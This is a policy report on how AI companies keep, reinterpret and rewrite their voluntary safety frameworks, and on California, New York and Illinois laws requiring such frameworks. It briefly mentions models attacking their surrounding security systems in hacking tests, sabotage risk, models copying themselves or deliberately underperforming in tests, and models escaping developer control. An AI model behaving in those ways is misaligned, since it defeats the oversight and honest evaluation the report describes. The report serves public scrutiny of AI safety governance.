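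Stein-Perlman has since stopped working on the site, which he now lists among his previous work. His profile describes him as researching donation opportunities but doesn't explain why he left. With no staff or funding, the site had little chance of continuing without him.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would report publicly on its models, including their safety tests. At Seoul in 2024, it also promised "public transparency" about its testing and agreed to disclose how any outsiders, such as governments, took part.

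On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public without publishing anything about safety testing. Journalists were the first to notice. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that there was no model card (Google's term for a system card) because the release was "experimental". On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that the missing card appeared to break Google's promises. Google did not answer Fortune's question about whether the British or American government's AI institute had tested the model, though it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

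Google then published a model card, which critics called minimal, but detailed information on safety tests took more than a month to appear, according to TIME. In July a member of Parliament asked the British government whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark did not say whether it had, but replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that its AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) reproduces the exchange).

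In an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 60 British lawmakers accused the company on 29 August of breaking its promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). PauseAI (2025) organised and published the letter. A company spokesperson told TIME that Google DeepMind was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. The company also confirmed that it had not given the AI Security Institute the model before release.

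Whether Google broke its promise about the model card depends on how one reads it. The passages the lawmakers quoted set no date for publication, and Google could argue that an experimental release did not count. That is a weak defence for a model open to the public, since people need to know about safety tests when they start using a model, not a month later. Google has less room to dispute that it broke its promise to disclose how governments took part, because it left that question unanswered for just over five months after release.

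The letter can't have caused Google to publish its test results, because Google had published them months earlier. Press coverage may have sped up their publication, but Google might have published them at about that time anyway. The clearest effect of the outside pressure was that Google finally answered the question about the institute.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. Deep Think scored 84.6% on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later added that it had done more safety evaluations, and a week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own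 model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If she is right, users again had a new model before its documentation, this time for a week.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed the Seoul commitments too. On the deadline of 10 February 2025 it published an eight-page draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development", and did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards. The draft promised a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May.

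That date passed without any statement from xAI. The Midas Project pointed this out in a blog post a few days later, and TechCrunch then reported it (Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*). The tracker was useful simply because someone had written down the date and checked again when it came. In July, with the framework two months overdue, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

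xAI's framework (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the company's own deadline and more than six months after the one set at Seoul. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman complained that it had dropped the evaluation thresholds in the draft, but welcomed its plan to assess how xAI uses AI internally.

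By publishing the overdue framework, xAI fulfilled one promise. The framework also contained at least one limit that outsiders could check. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because this was a coding model.

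No public evidence connects the August framework to the Midas Project's complaint, and the three-month delay suggests that the complaint did not worry xAI much. The next version is easier to explain, because it is dated 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and xAI (2025) states in it that the framework complies with that law. In another version, from June 2026, xAI (2026) also addresses models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

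### What outsiders can't check

Both cases were easy to investigate because anyone could see that a model card or a framework was missing. Trackers depend on disclosure as much as scorecards do when they check promises about internal conduct, such as testing a model before staff use it or giving safety teams enough authority. Even the fact that a government institute had not tested Gemini before release became public only because Google confirmed it.

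When a promise is vaguely worded, people can disagree about whether it was kept even if the facts are public. Wang and colleagues' two scorers disagreed at first on almost a quarter of their verdicts, and the team named ambiguous wording as a main reason. Meta maintained that it had kept its promise to share information about risks because it had published material on its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond what was public. The White House had never specified whether published material was enough.

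Trackers can also discourage companies from making promises. Apple signed the White House commitments and finished last in the study, while xAI never signed them and so has no score. A company that cares about its record is therefore safest promising little, in words that nobody can test. A tracker could reduce this problem by listing companies that made no promise alongside those that broke one, and treating a refusal to commit as the worse result.

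Very few people check whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Anthropic has a public page that matches each of its voluntary commitments to what it has done, which saves trackers some effort, but someone still needs to check the company's account. In 2025 the Midas Project had one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston, and relied largely on unpaid volunteers. That August a man came to Johnston's home with a subpoena from OpenAI, one of a series it sent to nonprofits that had criticised it, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. A large developer has lawyers to handle such a demand, but Johnston had to deal with it himself while also being responsible for tracking companies' deadlines.

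## How companies apply, reinterpret and rewrite their own plans

Outsiders can record a broken promise, but a developer's executives decide what its safety framework requires in a particular case and can change the text. The best evidence that frameworks make companies do expensive things is Anthropic's new safeguards against weapons misuse in 2025 and OpenAI's partial pause of work on its Astra model in 2026. Both companies have also loosened their promises to pause.

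### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic used to group its required safeguards into packages called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model had to meet at least ASL-2. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At ASL-3, safeguards on the product had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the company had to protect the model's weights from theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic expected this level of security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

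Under the policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model fell well short of it. This rule mattered because the tests were inconclusive. Anthropic (2026) later explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results.

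Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard for the relevant models in May 2025. To meet it, the company developed filters that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. The safeguards had no end date, and Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them. It describes the cost as reasonable.

Anthropic also relaxed the ASL-3 security standard in the month it had to meet it. From 14 May, the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have access to the systems that handle model weights or can request it. Previously, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. That is a reasonable view of the weapons risk, but Anthropic will struggle to persuade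 outsiders that the timing was a coincidence.

Anthropic credits its policy with speeding up work on these safeguards by making them a condition of launch. Other companies have since introduced similar filters, and in June 2025 OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology. So Anthropic would probably have built some kind of filter anyway, though the comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI was also acting under a framework. The policy probably made the most difference through its burden of proof, since a company without that rule could have treated unclear test results as a reason to delay safeguards.

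### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI's duty to halt work on a Critical model was first tested on 7 August 2026, when it announced its doubts about Astra and paused only the work that did not meet its new security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, while some training and testing continued under the new controls. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

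Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI arguably fell short, because it kept developing Astra while still working out its new security requirements. If it began on 1 September, when OpenAI classified the model as Critical, the company had acted more than three weeks early. OpenAI itself decided how to read the framework, as it had when critics disputed its reading in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

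OpenAI also decided when the safeguards were sufficient. On its own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, and OpenAI also had filters and monitoring. But the framework sets no refusal rate that a Critical model must reach, so outsiders could not have known in advance whether 91.5% would be enough.

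**Much of the slowdown had a cause other than the Astra finding.** OpenAI attributes its two-week training pause, which covered some of Astra's training, to the Hugging Face incident. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee told a security conference earlier in the week of the Astra announcement that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI ties narrower steps to the Astra finding. Besides the partial pause, it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools (rather than just training and evaluations), delayed the release, and initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

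OpenAI might have taken some of these steps without a framework. Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, yet in June 2026 the company gave the public only a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and an executive called the release "deliberately more conservative". Worry about a disaster, or about being blamed for one, can lead a developer to take precautions it never promised. The framework's clearest contribution may have been to give OpenAI a category to announce for a model that no outsider could yet examine.

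### How the promises to pause changed

The table compares earlier and later promises at three companies.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **May 2025:** "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", if a new model is at least as capable as one that needs it | **February 2026:** will delay development "as needed" if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. **April 2026:** adds that it remains free to pause in other cases |
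| OpenAI | **December 2023:** no release of a model above "medium" risk, and no further development of one above "high" | **April 2025:** may release High or Critical models with sufficient safeguards; halts development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards; may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Google DeepMind | **May 2024:** would put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready | **February 2025:** its response "may" include a hold |

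Anthropic's pledge to pause had an exception well before 2026. A footnote in the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival without equivalent protections reached a threshold or was about to. If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reversed the company's default on pausing. Previously, the company had to pause unless it could point to a reckless rival. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are being careful. The change matters most in cases of doubt, because the company can now continue where it once had to stop.

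OpenAI's change is harder to judge. OpenAI (2023) measured risk after safeguards, so a very capable model could still count as "medium" if it was well protected. The 2025 version classifies the model's capability and treats the adequacy of its safeguards as a separate question. This is partly a change of labels. Experts were split on the update, though several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily (Fortune, 2025). The clause on rivals loosens the plan more, even with its conditions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also put some dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests, into a category for further research because it lacked good ways to measure them.

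Google DeepMind changed "would" to "may", although its earlier text already allowed other precautions instead of a hold. Meta was more direct in its February 2025 framework, saying it would stop developing any model that posed a critical risk the company could not mitigate.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that all four companies had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. They called this a moving goalpost. The reviewers grouped together changes of very different sizes, of which Anthropic's is the clearest. A weaker pledge also doesn't always mean weaker conduct, since OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra the month after the report appeared.

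By then, the companies were talking about pausing together instead. Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But the institute notes that all these calls depended on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, under terms that others could verify. None of the three offered to pause first or defined what would start or end a pause.

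### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research more than any other threshold. It is meant to catch a runaway feedback loop. Under the 2025 policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The company needed at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, for a model that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

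On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first of these levels, but said that the level was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the entry-level threshold and the requirement for ASL-4 security.

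The new threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity, because doubling the productivity of a research team does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic's July version added a worked example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold gain:

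*3 × 3 = 9*

Two such years in one would give:

*9 × 9 = 81*

So progress counts as doubled if the yearly gain rises from 9-fold to about 81-fold. Anthropic also specified that the threshold is not met if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, however much of the work AI is doing. Anthropic argues that steady progress gives no strong grounds to expect a runaway acceleration. This exclusion makes the definition more precise but the threshold harder to reach.

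Even so, Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, stated that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the system card was about a single model and the announcement was about the company's overall rate of progress.

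Under the current policy, Anthropic plans at this threshold to do ambitious security research, log all its critical AI development work, test its models' behaviour and submit its risk reports to outside review. It must delay development only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies. Later that month it did delay training its next model, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as voluntary. The 2025 policy might not have forced a pause in November either, since its thresholds applied to particular models. But it put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so an "uncertain" assessment of Mythos 5.2 could have been enough to require ASL-4 security.

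Not all of Anthropic's other revisions in 2026 loosened the policy. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, a higher bar than giving significant help. But the weapon now needs to be capable only of harm on the scale of COVID-19, rather than far worse harm. It is hard to say whether the threshold is now stricter or looser overall.

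### The case for rewriting

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chat programs, and it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't know what models at those levels would be like. It assumed that it would be easy to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, and that by then governments would have seen the danger and stepped in. Neither happened. Test results were ambiguous, so Anthropic had little evidence to persuade others with, and American politics turned towards competitiveness.

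The highest levels of safeguards began to look unachievable for a single company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause until it reached that standard, the pause might never have ended, and the company would have lost the ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how others build them. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

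Anthropic could have avoided the embarrassment of a rewrite by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would always comply. It argues that this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy. Instead, it revised the text openly and explained why before it reached those levels, which at least let employees, customers and legislators know which protection they could no longer count on. An honest revision is better than leaving an abandoned promise in the policy, where people would go on relying on it.

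OpenAI's conduct after the Astra finding supports the argument about competition. Within two weeks of the announcement, the company asked California to require all large developers to monitor their models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against the state's AI safety law a year earlier. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could also shield OpenAI from smaller competitors. Both motives are plausible, and either way a company already paying for a safeguard has good reason to want its rivals to pay too.

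### The case against

Critics reply that a pause was always going to be costly and competition fierce, so a promise that gives way to those pressures was never a real constraint. According to thezvi, many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. If the company best known for such promises can't keep them, there is little reason to believe other companies' promises.

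The record fits a weaker version of this criticism. ASL-3 did constrain Anthropic, which had to build safeguards against a danger it could not confirm. But the company dropped the promise before reaching the levels where keeping it might have meant stopping for a long time. The policy seems to have bound Anthropic only as long as the burden was moderate. That has some value, but the original promise had no such limit.

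Competition also doesn't justify the whole rewrite. The 2025 footnote already covered reckless rivals, and Anthropic admitted in February that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop while others race ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and widened the exception, for example by allowing itself to resume after a fixed period if its rivals had not slowed down. That would have ruled out an endless pause but still required Anthropic to stop first and justify restarting. OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks and still released Astra, so a company that pauses briefly on its own doesn't necessarily lose its place at the frontier.

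### Whether punishment makes promises vaguer

Some people worry that punishing companies for broken promises only teaches them to make vague promises that are harder to break. Anthropic's first review of its own compliance, in October 2024, may look like an example. The company found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and make its rules more flexible. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped a numerical safety margin that it could not reliably measure.

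But nobody had punished Anthropic for these lapses, which it found itself, published voluntarily and judged to pose minimal risk. The difficulty of following the rules was enough to make it loosen them. Google DeepMind likewise softened its wording on pauses in February 2025, before the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro and without having been penalized for a breach.

Criticism has sometimes led to clearer wording. Anthropic clarified its automated research threshold in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the February wording was ambiguous. The same update stated that the company could still pause in circumstances the policy did not cover. Neither change demanded much of Anthropic, so this example shows only that complaints can improve the wording of a promise, not that they can restore a burdensome one.

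The better evidence for the worry is that Anthropic now puts its most specific promises in a roadmap of safety goals with target dates, which it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, by its own assessment. The goal was precise enough for a miss to be clear, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it, but missing it would have broken no binding promise.

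Anthropic also covers its legal obligations in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and states that its main policy does not use the legal definition of catastrophic risk. Laws differ and change, which are ordinary reasons to separate the two, but the separation also lets a company keep its more ambitious plans out of the text it writes for regulators.

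## State laws that require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that skips a safeguard it promised can now face a lawsuit from the state as well as bad publicity, but the company still chooses which safeguards to promise. New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely follow California's, and both start to take effect on 1 January 2027.

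### Who SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

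Only large developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the act's fines apply only to large developers, so it sets no penalty for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

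- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The definition also doesn't cover a model that harms thousands of people in separate small incidents.

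### What a large developer has to do

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The text has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
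4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry all this out
10. managing risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

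The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. Anthropic's own rule is stricter, because it requires Anthropic to publish changes by the day they take effect.

When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card with this information is enough. To "deploy" means to make the model available to a third party for use, so a company that keeps a model to itself does not have to publish a report on it.

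The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if harm has already happened.

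**Misleading statements.** A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The act excuses a statement made in good faith only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances. So a company that said its filter was running, and honestly believed it, could still be liable if it had never checked.

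The developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### How a company's own sentence becomes a legal duty

In 2024, a company that broke the promise "If a model reaches high cyber capability, we will apply safeguard X before release" risked little beyond criticism. Now the company has to describe its approach to safeguards in its framework and follow that framework, so the promise becomes binding when the company includes it. If the company's tests show high cyber capability and it releases the model without X, it has violated the act. If its system card also claims that it followed the framework, that is probably a second violation. The attorney general can sue for a fine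 of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it was.

A company that writes "we may consider safeguard X" has still described its approach, so it can release the model without X and comply with SB 53. The law does not specify how dangerous a model must be before it needs safeguards, or how well they must work. Replacing "will" with "may" therefore lowers a company's legal risk, although Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for that kind of wording. The attorney general can seek a fine if a company fails to publish a "compliant document". A framework that leaves out one of the ten required topics would probably count as a failure, but it is much less clear that one addressing all ten vaguely would.

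The company can also change its framework. Suppose it deletes the promise about X on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday, and publishes the new framework with a justification three weeks later. The act does not settle whether the old promise still applied on Tuesday. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework the public can read. The company could reply that allowing 30 days to publish a change is pointless if the change has no force until it is published.

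Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, so a customer or a victim cannot use the act to enforce a framework. The act also gives no state official the power to block a release.

### What a fine costs

For the smallest company that counts as large, the maximum fine is a tiny share of revenue:

*$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%*

This is about 17.5 hours of sales, or less than an hour for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue.

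With the New York and Illinois laws added, a company that broke the same promise in all three states could owe $3 million for the first violation from 2028, when all three framework duties will be in force. Each later violation could cost $7 million, because New York and Illinois raise their maximum fines to $3 million after the first. The developer in the earlier example saved $20 million a year by not running safeguard X. Even if the states caught every violation and won the maximum each time, the developer's fines would not exceed those savings until the fourth violation (3 + 7 + 7 + 7 = $24 million). With a 20% chance of being caught and found in breach, it would take 15 violations.

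How a court counts violations could matter more than the maximum fine per violation. If each day of noncompliance were a separate violation, a year of it could cost a developer up to $365 million in California alone, enough to deter almost anyone. California's act doesn't define a violation precisely enough to rule this out. But New York and Illinois set a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to register and no daily penalty for breaking a framework, which suggests that their legislators did not intend daily fines for breaking one.

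Most of the deterrent would still have to come from losing customers, staff or investors. The law would contribute to that deterrent mainly by producing an official finding that the company broke its own rules, which scorecards and trackers cannot provide.

### Capable models below the threshold

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was meant to identify the most advanced models. Soon after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie expected other major developers to exceed it soon, but warned that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below the threshold.

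Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial run. SB 53 also counts this later training.

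Anthropic probably still falls under the law. A company needs to have trained, or begun to train, only one model above the threshold to be covered, and a reply to the LessWrong post points out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed it. But most of the duties apply model by model. For a Claude model below the threshold, the law doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report, report incidents, or cover the model in its legal framework. The ban on misleading statements also has little to apply to, because the act defines catastrophic risk as coming only from frontier models. The whistleblower provisions, however, cover other foundation models as well. Anthropic publishes system cards for models below the threshold anyway, but the public is again relying on it to do so voluntarily.

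The way the act counts later training can produce odd results. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the initial run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its scores:

*7 × 10²⁵ + 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶*

This is a frontier model, though neither stage alone used enough operations to make it one. If reinforcement learning had used only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵ and the law would not apply to the model. A later update using another 2 × 10²⁵ would put the new version over the threshold even if it were barely better, but a much more capable successor trained from scratch with 9 × 10²⁵ would remain below it.

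The act does not mention computing used to generate training data or to train a large model that then teaches a smaller one, so it is unclear whether that computing counts toward the final model's total. If it doesn't, a developer could use a model far above the threshold to build a very capable one below it. The large model would make the company a frontier developer, but the company could sell the small one without publishing a transparency report.

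According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident because their threshold was based only on training compute, set at 10²⁶ operations. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

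A lower threshold would help for a while. Anthropic assumed in its worked example of a normal year that training methods become three times as efficient. At that rate, they would become nine times as efficient in two years, which would offset nearly all of a tenfold cut in the threshold. The technology investor David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵, which also appears in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post). SB 53 would limit that problem because startups with less than $500 million in revenue would not need a framework.

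California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can predict how much computing power they will use because they plan their training budgets, but outsiders have trouble verifying the figures because developers usually keep them secret. A test of dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly, but a company can't run it before the model is trained. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its initial training, would miss some of the risk, since Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The best option is probably to cover any model that passes either a computing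 threshold or a capability test, so that the law also covers capable models trained with less computing power.

### One document or two

SB 53 allows a company to write a legal framework separate from its existing safety policy. xAI uses one document for both purposes, while Anthropic keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each promise in the legal document adds legal risk, which gives a company a reason to promise less there than in its safety policy. Having two documents does not prove that Anthropic has done this, but it means California may not be able to enforce a promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

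Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework may not protect a company completely. The act defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The attorney general could argue that Anthropic's voluntary policy fits this description whatever the company calls it. Anthropic could answer that it has named another document as its framework, and that the policy does not use the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

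The ban on misleading statements also applies to what a developer writes elsewhere about managing catastrophic risk. If a company claimed in a voluntary policy to be using a safeguard it had switched off, the state could sue over the claim. A broken promise is harder to challenge this way, because "we will apply X" was not necessarily misleading if the company meant it at the time.

### New York and Illinois

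New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The changes brought the act much closer to SB 53. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations, and adopted California's revenue test for large developers (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

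The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act, contained in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
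| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
| Developers with fuller duties | Over $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
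| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

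The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three acts as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. The strictest rule will often determine what developers do. For example, a company that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little from California's 15-day deadline.

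New York's law may be easier to strengthen than California's. The new office can write rules to carry out the act, and may consider requiring more reporting or publication. It must also agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California lets the developer choose the schedule. Large developers will pay the office's running costs, so it will not depend entirely on the state budget. The duty to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" a risk also gives the attorney general a stronger basis for challenging a vague framework.

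In Illinois, the annual audit is the biggest addition. The computing threshold has the same weakness in all three states.

### Whether the rules are too light

The best argument for leaving the content to companies is that legislators know too little to write it themselves. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describe a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks what they claim. (Some of the report's writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the reports.)

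The computing threshold, one of the few technical numbers in SB 53, supports this argument because many advanced models fell below it within the law's first year. If legislators had also written fixed test scores and required safeguards into the act, some of those would probably be out of date too. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* makes the related argument that broader requirements could bury information about real risks. It also raised the concern that state laws were diverging, though New York's amendment has since removed much of that difference.

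California's law also bars large developers that have trained a frontier model from refusing to publish a framework or dropping one without giving a reason. Before 2026 a company could do either, and several refused to publish one after the Seoul summit.

Critics think California gave up too much. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), the bill lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The remaining provisions expose the most candid companies to the most legal risk, because the attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one.

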